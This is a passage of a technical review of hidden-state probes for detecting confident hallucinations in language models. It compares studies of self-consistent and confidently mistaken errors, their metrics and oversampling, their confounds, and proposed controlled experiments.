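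A disadvantage of a network with 1.1 million adjustable numbers is that it can easily memorise a small training set. To limit this, Tan and colleagues train for a fixed number of passes through the data and keep the version that does best on the validation set. Neither group tried both classifiers on the same errors. Their studies also differ in the type of error, the layer and the measure of success, so comparing their results can't show which classifier is better.

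The two groups also choose the layer differently. One uses layer 15 for every model, which is near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B but only about a third of the way through Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers. If the useful information is at a different depth in each model, results from a fixed layer will understate what a probe could do on some of them. Tan and colleagues avoid this by training a separate probe on every layer and picking the best.

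Picking the best layer introduces its own bias, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If 32 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.80, and each validation result had an independent random error of 0.02, the best would score about 0.84 on average. The real bias is probably smaller because neighbouring layers are similar, but the final score still has to come from data that wasn't used to choose the layer.

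Both groups use the last token because the model has processed the whole answer by then, so even a middle layer at that position can combine information about the question and the answer. A probe on the last token of the question could be used to stop the model before it wrote anything, but it would have to predict whether the model would hallucinate.

Choosing a token is harder in longer answers, because the false claim may come many tokens before the end. A probe can average the hidden states over all the tokens, as Anthropic does in one probe described on its Alignment Science blog, or score every token and keep the highest score. An attention probe instead learns how much weight to give each token.

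*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that existing probe designs struggled when inputs became much longer, and proposed new designs for that case. Its probes detect misuse rather than factual errors, but the result suggests that a last-token probe developed on answers of a few words may not suit long ones.

### What the probe learns to predict

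The labels matter more than the classifier, because they determine which answers the probe learns to treat alike. The table shows the labels for three possible targets. A label of 1 means the probe should give a high score.

| Answer | Correctness | Semantic entropy | High-certainty error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all samples agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, samples differ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, samples differ | 1 | 1 | Left out, or made rarer |
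| Wrong, all samples agree | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A correctness probe's training data labels unanimous errors as wrong, but if one error in ten is unanimous, these errors contribute only a tenth of the wrong-answer terms in the loss.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) computed semantic entropy by sampling several answers to each question, then trained logistic regression to predict from a hidden state whether the entropy was high or low. They tried every layer and also tested the probe on hidden states from before the model began its answer. The finished probe needs only one answer, so it avoids most of the computation that semantic entropy requires.

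They expected entropy to be easier to predict than truth, because entropy is a property of the model, whereas truth labels depend on outside information that may be wrong. *SEReDeEP* (2025) later built these probes into a detector for systems that answer from retrieved documents, and reported that replacing sampling with a probe reduced precision by about 10%.

However, this target is a poor choice for unanimous errors because they get the label 0, like unanimous right answers, so the loss penalises the probe for giving them high scores. A probe that predicted the labels perfectly would have the same AUROC ceiling of 0.5 on these errors as semantic entropy.

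An imperfect probe might do slightly better if unanimous errors tend to be a little less certain than unanimous right answers. Its score varies continuously, so it could distinguish an answer with a probability of 0.90 from one with 0.99 even when ten samples of each happen to agree.

It probably wouldn't help much, though. Token probability also measures certainty on a continuous scale, and Tan and colleagues found that its AUROC on self-consistent errors was only 0.46 to 0.63. Neither they nor Simhi and colleagues report testing a semantic entropy probe on such errors, so we can only predict from its training that it would fail on them, though the prediction is fairly safe.

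### What oversampling changes

Tan's group trains only on high-certainty errors, which discards most of the wrong answers. Simhi's group keeps the other errors and oversamples the CM examples, meaning it uses them more than once. Using an example seven times has the same effect as multiplying its loss by seven.

The log-odds of a score s are ln[s/(1 − s)], which is the sum w·h + b. For an ideal probe, they split into two parts:

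ln[s/(1 − s)] = ln[p(h | wrong) / p(h | right)] + ln[π/(1 − π)]

The first part compares how common the hidden state h is among wrong and right answers in the training set. The second depends only on π, the share of training examples that are wrong. Oversampling CM errors changes the first part by changing the mix of wrong answers. If it also increases π, the second part rises.

A change in the first part can make the probe rely on different information. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state matter, one related to uncertainty and the other to a different sign of error. Right answers average (0, 0), uncertain errors (2, 0) and certain errors (0, 1). Within each group, the two numbers vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A simple probe could use as its weights the average for wrong answers minus the average for right answers.

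| Certain errors as a share of all errors | Weights | AUROC on uncertain errors | AUROC on certain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | (1.6, 0.2) | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 65% | (0.7, 0.65) | 0.85 | 0.68 |

Oversampling greatly improves this probe on high-certainty errors and makes it somewhat worse on uncertain ones. It helps only because the second number contains some information about high-certainty errors. If those errors also averaged (0, 0), oversampling would not help.

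The second part of the formula changes only the intercept. If the share of wrong answers rises from 50% to 65%, the ideal intercept rises by ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. An answer that scored 0.40 (log-odds of −0.41) would then score 0.55 (log-odds of 0.21). With a threshold of 0.5, the probe would now withhold this answer, even though its weights are unchanged. Lowering the original probe's threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would have the same effect.

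### What is the 65% a share of?

It is unclear how much of each effect to expect in *HACK*. Simhi and colleagues write that they oversampled CM examples by "increasing their proportion in training to 65%", but they don't explain in the main text or the appendices what this is a proportion of. The answer is presumably in their released code.

Suppose the training set begins with 500 right answers, 400 uncertain errors and 100 CM errors:

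- If CM examples become 65% of the *wrong answers*, the 100 CM errors have to fill about 743 places, so the probe sees each one about seven times. If the researchers also keep the numbers of right and wrong answers equal, the ideal intercept doesn't get this extra shift.
- If CM examples become 65% of *all the training examples*, the 100 CM errors have to fill about 1,671 places, or about 17 each. Because the uncertain errors are still there, wrong answers now make up about 81% of the training set, and the ideal intercept rises by about 1.4.

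The second reading seems closer to the wording. If it is correct, the probe would also be much more likely to flag any answer, so the 0.62 calculated above may be too low. That figure applies if the remaining 35% of the examples are all correct answers.

Repeating CM errors adds no new information, and a flexible probe may learn accidental features of those particular answers. If the probe already fits all its training labels almost perfectly, the loss on the CM examples is close to zero, so multiplying it by seven may change very little. The effect of oversampling therefore depends on the penalty and the size of the training set.

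### Telling a better probe from a stricter one

The CM-Score is the share of CM errors that a method removes or withholds, so a stricter probe can get a higher score without separating right from wrong answers any better. Suppose two CM errors and two right answers have the scores in the second column, and the intercept then rises by 0.62:

| Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| CM error A | 0.60 | 0.74 |
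| CM error B | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Right answer A | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Right answer B | 0.20 | 0.32 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the CM-Score rises from 50% to 100%. But the probe now also withholds one of the two right answers, up from none. The order of the four answers hasn't changed, so the AUROC stays at 0.75.

AUROC can therefore separate the two effects, as long as high-certainty errors are the only wrong answers in the test. Tan and colleagues report AUROC and use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a shift in the intercept can't explain their results.

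A second way to compare probes is to measure recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. The researcher sets each probe's threshold so that it withholds, say, 5% of the right answers in a validation set, then compares how many high-certainty errors each probe catches. This is often more informative than AUROC, which also counts performance at false-alarm rates that no user would accept.

Simhi and colleagues report CM-Scores and accuracies but no AUROC, so their 1% to 5% advantage over existing methods could come from a better probe, from flagging more answers or from both. Accuracy on right answers is a partial check. If it stays the same or rises while the CM-Score goes up, the probe has improved. If it falls, the two figures alone aren't enough to tell whether an ordinary probe with a lower threshold would have done just as well.

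Another useful control would be a probe trained with all kinds of errors oversampled, so that wrong answers make up the same share of its training set as they do for the specialised probe. Its intercept would rise by a similar amount, but the mix of errors would stay the same. If the specialised probe still caught more CM errors than this control at the same false-alarm rate, the gain would have to come from the choice of examples.

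## Do specialised probes find a signal that ordinary probes miss?

A specialised probe can beat an ordinary one only if the hidden states behind high-certainty errors differ from those behind right answers and a probe trained on ordinary errors misses at least part of that difference. Tan's group provides the best evidence on the first condition and Simhi's group on the second.

### Is there a signal in the hidden states?

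Tan and colleagues trained and tested one probe on self-consistent errors and another on inconsistent ones, using the matched, equal-sized datasets described above. They did this for four models, separately on SciQ and TriviaQA, and also tested three methods that need no training.

Two of these are token probability and semantic entropy. For the third, P(True), the model is shown the question and its own answer, then asked whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The probability it assigns to "A" is its confidence in the answer. If that probability is 0.7, the answer's suspicion score is 0.3.

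The table shows the AUROCs. The first number in each cell is for self-consistent errors and the second for inconsistent errors.

| Model and dataset | Token probability | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciQ | 0.63 / 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.62 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.80 | 0.52 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciQ | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.89 |
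| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.54 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, SciQ | 0.55 / 0.75 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.71 / 0.85 | 0.44 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.96 |
| Mistral-12B, SciQ | 0.59 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.36 / 0.82 | 0.77 / 0.87 |
| Mistral-12B, TriviaQA | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.91 |

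The probe's advantage was largest on self-consistent errors, where sampling fails. On these errors, it beat the next best method by 0.07 to 0.21 in all eight rows. On inconsistent errors, semantic entropy nearly matched the probe and was slightly ahead in two rows.

P(True) also scored above chance on self-consistent errors in every row, though only barely for Qwen2.5-14B on SciQ. This means a model prompted to judge its own answer can sometimes detect an error that it makes every time it answers the question. The comparison with the probe isn't quite fair, because the probe was trained on labelled examples from the same dataset and could have learned which topics the model tends to get wrong.

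### Could the probes just be reading certainty?

If samples disagree for some right answers in the self-consistent set, a probe could do well by treating certainty as a sign of error, the opposite of what semantic entropy does.

Reversing semantic entropy would turn its AUROC of 0.36 for Mistral on SciQ into 0.64. In the table's other seven rows, reversed semantic entropy would score between 0.46 and 0.56, and reversed token probability would never score above 0.54. The probes scored between 0.75 and 0.86, so they were probably detecting mostly something other than certainty.

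This helps address the doubt Huang and colleagues raised when they translated hidden states into predicted tokens and saw no early warning of confident errors. The two papers defined confident errors differently, but the most likely explanation for the probes' success is that the translation leaves out useful information.

In the earlier paper *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions many times and sorted the errors by the pattern of answers. Sometimes the model kept giving the same wrong answer, and sometimes it switched between two answers or gave many different ones. They found that a probe could predict the type of error from the hidden states, and that a model may encode the right answer yet consistently give a wrong one.

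Predicting the type of error is a different task from detecting one, though. A probe can tell a repeated mistake from an inconsistent one just by measuring certainty, but that doesn't help it tell a repeated mistake from a repeated correct answer. Tan's comparison is therefore more relevant here.

### Why do the probes do worse on self-consistent errors?

The probe's AUROC was lower on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones in all eight rows, by 0.06 to 0.14. Tan and colleagues don't give error margins. With 100 wrong and 100 right answers in a test set, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.03, so some individual gaps could be much larger or smaller than reported. But chance is unlikely to produce a gap in the same direction every time.

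They conclude that a model's own hidden states may not contain enough information to detect self-consistent errors. That is possible, but a probe that reads one token at one layer gives only a lower bound on how much information those states contain. There are two other explanations for the gap.

The first is that inconsistent errors give the probe an extra clue. A probe can recognise them by their uncertainty as well as by whatever gives away self-consistent errors. The bell-curve model from the previous section shows how much this could matter. If wrong answers score d standard deviations higher than right ones on average, then

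AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The probes' AUROC averaged 0.81 on self-consistent errors across the eight rows, which corresponds to a d of about 1.2. Semantic entropy averaged 0.88 on inconsistent errors, or a d of about 1.7. If inconsistent errors contained both this uncertainty signal and the signal the probes found in self-consistent errors, and the two were independent, the combined d would be √(1.2² + 1.7²), or about 2.1, and the AUROC would be 0.93. The probes averaged 0.91 on inconsistent errors. So the loss of the uncertainty signal could explain the whole gap between 0.91 and 0.81, even if the other signal is equally strong in both kinds of error. This calculation is rough because the way Tan's group selected inconsistent errors inflates the 0.88.

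The second explanation is grading mistakes, which are probably more common among self-consistent errors. Suppose 10% of these "errors" are correct answers. Even a perfect detector would rank those no better than chance, so its measured AUROC would be at most 0.95. A measured score of 0.81 would then correspond to a true score of about 0.84.

Whatever its cause, the gap is larger in practice than the AUROCs suggest. In the bell-curve model, if a user is willing to withhold 5% of the right answers, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 catches about 60% of the errors, and one with an AUROC of 0.81 catches about a third.

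### How the CM-Score works

Tan's results show that a probe trained on self-consistent errors can detect them, but not whether an ordinary probe would have done as well. Simhi and colleagues compared a specialised probe with an ordinary one using the CM-Score, which is the share of CM errors that a method corrects or withholds.

The score has two versions because first-token probability, the probability gap and semantic entropy don't always classify the same errors as certain. The strict version counts only errors that all three measures classify as certain. The flexible version, CM-F, counts any error that at least one measure classifies as certain.

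Suppose a model makes 100 errors on known questions. Of these, 12 count as certain on all three measures and 40 count as certain on at least one. If a method withholds 6 of the 12 and 24 of the 40, its strict score is 50% and its flexible score is 60%.

Certainty-based methods will almost inevitably score low, especially in the strict version, because they are tested on errors that were selected for looking certain. Semantic entropy has much the same problem on Tan's self-consistent errors. The probes don't have this problem, so the comparison between the two probes is the most informative part of the experiment.

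### What happened when HACK compared the methods?

The experiment covered the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of method | What the researchers tried | Rank on the CM-Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asking the model to reflect on its answer, or telling it to use examples that don't exist ("null-shot" prompting) | Lowest |
| Certainty | Withholding answers when the samples are diverse or have low probability on average | Third |
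| Ordinary probe | Logistic regression on layer 15 at the last token | Second |
| CM-tuned probe | The same probe with CM errors oversampled | Highest |

The first of the two certainty methods measures diversity by dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of samples, so ten samples with three distinct answers have a diversity of 0.3. The second, predictive entropy, averages −ln p over the samples, where p is the probability of each sampled answer. Three samples with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.84, compared with 0.11 if all three have a probability of 0.9. Unlike semantic entropy, predictive entropy doesn't group answers by meaning.

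Simhi and colleagues report the scores as bar charts, averaged over the models and prompts. The averages for the prompting methods cover only the three instruction-tuned models, because base models aren't trained to follow instructions. These averages therefore aren't strictly comparable with the others. The main results are for Natural Questions, and the TriviaQA results are similar.

The certainty methods did well on errors in general but much worse on CM errors. This fits the results of an early version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, which tested only certainty-based methods. All of them left a significant share of the errors in place, and sampling diversity did worst.

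The ordinary probe's CM-Score was close to its other results. This matters more here than the CM-tuned probe's first place, because if an ordinary probe already handles CM errors almost as well as other errors, specialised training has little to correct.

This may be because CM errors are common enough among errors on known questions that the ordinary probe was probably trained on a fair number of them. An ordinary probe trained on a dataset where such errors are rarer might do worse.

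### How much does the 1% to 5% gain tell us?

*HACK* reports in its introduction that the CM-tuned probe outperforms existing methods by 1% to 5%, and describes the gains as "slight" in its limitations section. The ordinary probe was the best of the existing methods, so the figure is presumably the gap between the two probes. I assume below that it is in percentage points.

A gain of this size could involve very few answers. Suppose each of the six models has 100 CM errors in its test set, and the two probes disagree on 10% of them, or 60 errors in total. A one-point gain would mean that the CM-tuned probe was right on 33 of the 60 and the ordinary probe on 27, which could easily happen by chance. A five-point gain would mean a split of 45 to 15, which would be hard to explain by chance.

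Even a real gain might only reflect a stricter probe. Suppose the ordinary probe has an AUROC of 0.81 on CM errors and catches 60% of them. In the bell-curve model, it also withholds about 16% of the right answers. Here is what happens if we simply lower its threshold:

| CM errors caught | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|
| 60% | 16.4% |
| 61% | 17.1% |
| 63% | 18.5% |
| 65% | 19.9% |

So an ordinary probe could match a gain of one to five points by withholding roughly one to four more right answers in every hundred. To rule this out, we'd need to know the accuracy on right answers to within about a percentage point.

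Simhi and colleagues expected oversampling to have "minimal impact on overall accuracy", and they measured accuracy on right answers as well as on errors. But the text doesn't give the change in accuracy on right answers, and they don't describe setting the two probes' thresholds so that both withhold the same share of right answers. Overall accuracy can also stay the same when a probe withholds more right answers, if it catches enough additional errors.

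The small gain also suggests that oversampling didn't change the probe much. In the same model, raising a well-calibrated probe's intercept by 0.62, one of the possibilities in the previous section, would increase its CM-Score from 60% to about 78%. The actual increase was much smaller, which would make sense if the researchers kept the numbers of right and wrong answers equal or if the ordinary probe already fitted its training examples closely.

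Two related publications make the same claim. The abstract of the published version of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports that a probe-based method beats existing methods on CHOKE errors, and *Systematization, Analysis, and Mitigation of LLMs Hallucinations* reports the same for a probe aimed at CM errors. The second paper's categories match those in *HACK* and its score is nearly the same, so it appears to be another account of the same work and shouldn't count as a replication.

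### What test would settle the question?

The most direct test is to train probes on different kinds of errors and test every probe on every kind. For self-consistent and inconsistent errors, this gives four combinations:

| | Tested on self-consistent errors | Tested on inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on self-consistent errors** | 0.75–0.86 | Not reported |
| **Trained on inconsistent errors** | Not reported | 0.86–0.96 |

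The figures come from Tan and colleagues, who always trained and tested each probe on the same kind of error, even when the training and test datasets differed.

The missing results matter because very different situations could produce the two known ones. Take the toy probe from the previous section, with one number for uncertainty and one for some other sign of error. Right answers again average (0, 0). Here are two possibilities:

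- **Shared signal.** Self-consistent errors average (0, 1.23) and inconsistent errors average (1.44, 1.23). The second number is equally useful for both.
- **Separate signals.** Self-consistent errors average (0, 1.23) and inconsistent errors average (1.89, 0). The second number is useful only for self-consistent errors.

The table shows the AUROC for each possibility. The "mixed" probe, trained on four inconsistent errors for every self-consistent one, stands in for an ordinary correctness probe.

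| Errors in training | Errors in test | Shared signal | Separate signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent | Self-consistent | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Inconsistent | Inconsistent | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Inconsistent | Self-consistent | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Self-consistent | Inconsistent | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | Self-consistent | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Mixed | Inconsistent | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The first two rows match the averages in Tan's experiment under both possibilities, so we can't use those averages to tell which is closer to the truth. Specialised training is essential if the signals are separate, because it raises the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.56 to 0.81. If the signal is shared, an ordinary probe already gets 0.74 and specialised training improves on it only modestly.

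The mixed probe's overall AUROC would be 0.87 with a shared signal and 0.84 with separate ones. The difference is small because the probe gets 0.91 on inconsistent errors in both cases, and those make up most of its test set. Few people would notice the problem without splitting the errors by type.

The existing evidence weakly suggests that CM errors share a signal with other errors. In *HACK*, the ordinary probe did almost as well on CM errors as on others, and oversampling added little. Cho and colleagues' ordinary probes also succeeded on TruthfulQA, which points the same way because a model may well repeat popular misconceptions with confidence.

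But most of Tan's self-consistent errors probably aren't CM errors. An ordinary probe might do well on CM errors and still miss a false belief the model holds firmly.

### How to run the test fairly

A good version of the experiment would test every probe on the same right answers. If the right answers differ between test sets, one probe may look better only because its right answers were easier to recognise.

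It would also help to keep only correct answers whose samples are unanimous. Semantic entropy would then have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the self-consistent test set, if the same samples are used to select the answers and compute the score. A probe couldn't separate correct answers from hallucinations by detecting whether the samples agree. It might still detect small differences in certainty among unanimous answers, so the researchers should also report the AUROC for token probability.

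The training sets should all be the same size, with the same ratio of wrong to right answers. Otherwise a specialised probe could do worse simply because self-consistent errors are rarer and it has fewer examples to learn from. But someone building a detector would use all the errors available, so two more probes would be worth adding, one trained on the full mix and another on the same mix with self-consistent errors oversampled.

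The researchers should then compare the probes at the same false-alarm rate, such as 5%, as in the previous section. If they set the thresholds using 1,000 right answers in the validation set, the true rate would typically differ from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, so it's worth checking the rate on the test set too.

If two probes make different decisions on 10% of the self-consistent errors, the test set needs about 300 such errors to give an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in the share they catch, and about 2,000 for a two-point difference. A gain at the lower end of the range in *HACK* would therefore be very hard to confirm on a single model.

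This experiment would take Tan's group little extra work. They have already produced the labelled answers and trained a probe on each kind of error, so to get the two missing results they would mainly need to run each probe on the other test set.

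## Is the probe detecting error, or something that goes along with it?

A probe can get a good AUROC without detecting errors. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 science questions and 50 of 100 history questions wrong. A classifier that labels every history answer wrong and every science answer right has an AUROC of 0.74, even though it uses only the topic. Hidden states carry plenty of information about a question's topic, so a probe could learn the same rule.

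Tan's probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, not far above this.

### Rival explanations and their controls

| What the probe might detect | Why it would go along with error | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Models get hard questions wrong more often | Compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question |
| Topic | A model may know more science than history | Train a classifier on the text of the question alone |
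| Rarity of the subject | Models know less about obscure people and things | Use a popularity count as a rival detector |
| Length or type of answer | Wrong answers may be longer, or more often dates | Train a classifier on the answer's length and wording |
| The prompt that induced the error | Some prompts cause more errors than others | Train a classifier on which prompt it was |
| Remaining differences in certainty | Even selected errors may be slightly less certain than right answers | Pair each error with a right answer of the same probability |

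A probe that only detects obscure subjects may still be useful, but it will also flag correct answers about those subjects, and a popularity count might work just as well. Simhi's group avoids much of this problem by using only questions the model can answer.

The inducing prompt is mainly a concern for Simhi's errors. If the right answers in a training set came from the original prompt and the errors from an altered one, a probe could score perfectly by recognising the added text. The risk is small if both came from the same mix of prompts. For example, with two prompts used equally often and error rates of 4% and 6%, predicting errors from the prompt alone gives an AUROC of only 0.55. None of the studies in this section tests for traces of the prompt.

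### Can the question alone predict the error?

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) argues that a classifier can exploit differences between topics without detecting anything about what the model knows. It describes a second shortcut from incomplete answer lists. Suppose a dataset asks for a film in which an actor appeared but accepts only one title. The grader will mark many right answers wrong, and a classifier can predict this from the type of question. The paper proposes a metric, AQE, to measure how much such shortcuts contribute.

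*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares probes on three open models, with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, against classifiers that use only the question. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. The simplest classifier uses the words of the question. Others add features such as its length, its subject area and how hard Kazei expected it to be.

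Kazei also wrote a question set, ConfabQA, to remove a common confound. If a test mixes well-known facts with events from after the model's training data ends, a probe for correctness can succeed by recognising recent dates. On ConfabQA, text features alone identified the recent questions with 94% to 95% accuracy. The set therefore includes obscure older facts as well, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards. (It was Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.)

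The probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate at predicting correctness than the best rival classifier. It was 3.0 points ahead on questions from before the cutoff and 2.5 points behind on the obscure questions. Its leads may be partly luck, because its figure is the best of 29 layers, while the rival's is the best of four classifiers.

Llama 3.2 3B's probe beat the text classifiers by about 25 points on PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA. On PopQA, the margin was only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei points to a stage in Llama 3's training that taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. If this is the cause, training a model on its own high-certainty errors may make the remaining ones easier to detect, but a comparison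 of three model families can't establish that.

Kazei's probes have no access to an answer, so even a 25-point margin doesn't show that a probe detects errors. They may detect how familiar the subject is to the model, which a classifier can't easily learn from a few hundred questions. A stricter control would be a second probe on the last token of the question. If a probe with access to the answer does no better than this control, it is only predicting which questions the model will get wrong.

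### What do hidden states add to cheaper signals?

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, put all the cheap signals they could collect into one baseline, then measured how much hidden states improved it. The baseline combined five groups of signals:

- the answer chosen;
- its length and format;
- its text;
- token probabilities and agreement among samples;
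- the prompt.

The researchers trained a logistic regression on each group and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score from a probe on the hidden states.

The test used two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model had to recall the catalogue code for a type of attack or software weakness. An answer counted as an error only if it contained a code that doesn't exist, so a real but incorrect code didn't count as one. The second task used multiple-choice questions. The table shows the AUROCs.

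| Task and model | Cheap signals | Hidden states | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Recall, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probes did best on the recall task, but they also added the least there. For Qwen, using the code alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, probably because the same invented codes appeared in both the training and test sets. A list of known fake codes would have caught many of them.

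On the multiple-choice task, Llama usually explained its choice. When Li and colleagues added the full response to the baseline, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.026 to 0.052. Part of what the probe detected was therefore also in the text.

The gain also depended on the classifier. Qwen's gain on multiple choice fell from 0.029 to 0.005 when a small neural network replaced logistic regression, so a small gain may only reflect a poor probe.

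These figures average over errors of every kind, so the gain could be much larger for high-certainty errors. Suppose a fifth of Llama's multiple-choice errors are unanimous. The overall gain of 0.039 could then come from a gain of 0.19 on those errors, if the hidden states help only there, or from a gain of about 0.05 on the rest and none on the unanimous ones. Reporting the result separately for unanimous errors would show which is closer to the truth.

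### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question rules out difficulty, topic and rarity as explanations. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made this comparison in Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter looped model, meaning one that passes each token through the same layers repeatedly, in this case four times.

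The model solved logic puzzles in which it was given some facts and rules and had to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by then, because a probe could otherwise check the conclusion instead of predicting it. In an earlier version of the test, the probe read everything before the final-answer line, and more than half of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point.

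On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758 for predicting whether the answer would be right, while token probabilities got 0.515. But the number of reasoning steps and the length of the prompt together reached 0.686. Kirin therefore collected 1,164 new puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline:

| Predictor on the second set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
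| Token probabilities and puzzle features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The gain from hidden states was 0.153 over token probabilities alone but only 0.053 once the baseline included the puzzle features. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so it may be zero.

The first analysis had also combined the signals badly. It compressed 24,576 hidden-state values and a few easily computed features into a smaller set, which left the latter with almost no weight. The "combined" detector was then little more than the probe, so its lead over the baseline didn't measure what hidden states add. Other studies that merge features this way could have the same problem.

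Some signal remained when the puzzle was held fixed. In 73 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair were to the same puzzle, the probe gave the right answer the better score 74% of the time (95% confidence interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token probabilities and puzzle features. Difficulty can't explain this result, but the visible text can, since a simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens got 75%.

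In most pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe chose correctly 76% of the time when the wrong answer reached its conclusion first and 52% of the time when it didn't. The probe may therefore have detected early conclusions rather than error. It chose correctly 53% of the time on school mathematics problems and 57% of the time on a second version of the model, and both results are compatible with chance.

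### Same-question pairs for high-certainty errors

This test is hard to apply to high-certainty errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, there is no right answer from the model to compare it with.

This problem can be avoided for CM errors, because the model answers the same question correctly under another prompt, but the two prompts have to be balanced. Suppose the model gets 100 questions wrong under prompt A and right under prompt B, and another 100 right under A and wrong under B. Every question then appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and each prompt produces 100 of each, so neither the question nor the prompt alone can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Simhi's method should produce such pairs, although the right and wrong answers may still differ in certainty.

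If a model answers wrongly under every prompt, a researcher has to supply the right answer and have the model read it, which is called teacher forcing. Cho and colleagues trained their probes this way on TruthfulQA, which provides both right and wrong answers to each question. They kept all the answers to a question together, in either the training set or the test set. On the four models they used to compare methods, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while semantic entropy had 0.55 to 0.60 and P(True) had 0.44 to 0.64.

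Semantic entropy is a weak baseline here because it can't distinguish the two answers in a pair if both get the question's entropy. P(True) is a fairer comparison because it scores a particular answer.

Cho and colleagues also tested some rival explanations. A classifier given only the answer's length scored 0.54. When they reworded each answer five times, a probe still scored 0.926 on rewordings of answers it hadn't trained on. But many of TruthfulQA's right answers deny or qualify a popular claim, and rewording "nothing happens" as "there is no effect" keeps the denial, so the probe could still be detecting denials rather than correctness. Training a classifier on the words of the answers would show how much this matters.

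Steering Qwen2-7B along the probe's direction changed its error rate from 61% at one extreme to 52% at the other, while steering along a random direction changed it by less than one point. This suggests that the probe's direction is involved in how the model chooses its answers and isn't just a sign of their length or style. However, steering lowered the error rate by only about four points compared with the unmodified model.

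Teacher forcing introduces its own confound. When a model makes a high-certainty error, it gives the wrong answer a probability of perhaps 0.95 and the right answer 0.01. A probe could separate the two answers perfectly by treating the more probable one as wrong. This rule would do worse than chance in ordinary use, where probable answers are usually right.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that a teacher-forcing artefact raises AUROCs by up to 0.43 on four of six widely used datasets. Controlling for the artefact reduced most established detectors to near chance. Two supervised probes still reached 0.91 on one dataset, HaluBench, but on the harder RAGTruth every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Results from answers the model wrote itself therefore deserve more weight, though this doesn't show that Cho's results are inflated by a similar amount.

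### Errors that resemble recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why some errors may have no separate signal in a model's hidden states. A model might complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong link between Obama and Chicago. The same link might lead it to say that he was *born* in Chicago. If the model computes the right and the wrong answer in the same way, the hidden states may look alike.

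They tested this on base versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. To find out whether an error came from such a link, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the last token and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for distributions P and Q with average M is

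JS = ½ Σ P · ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q · ln(Q/M)

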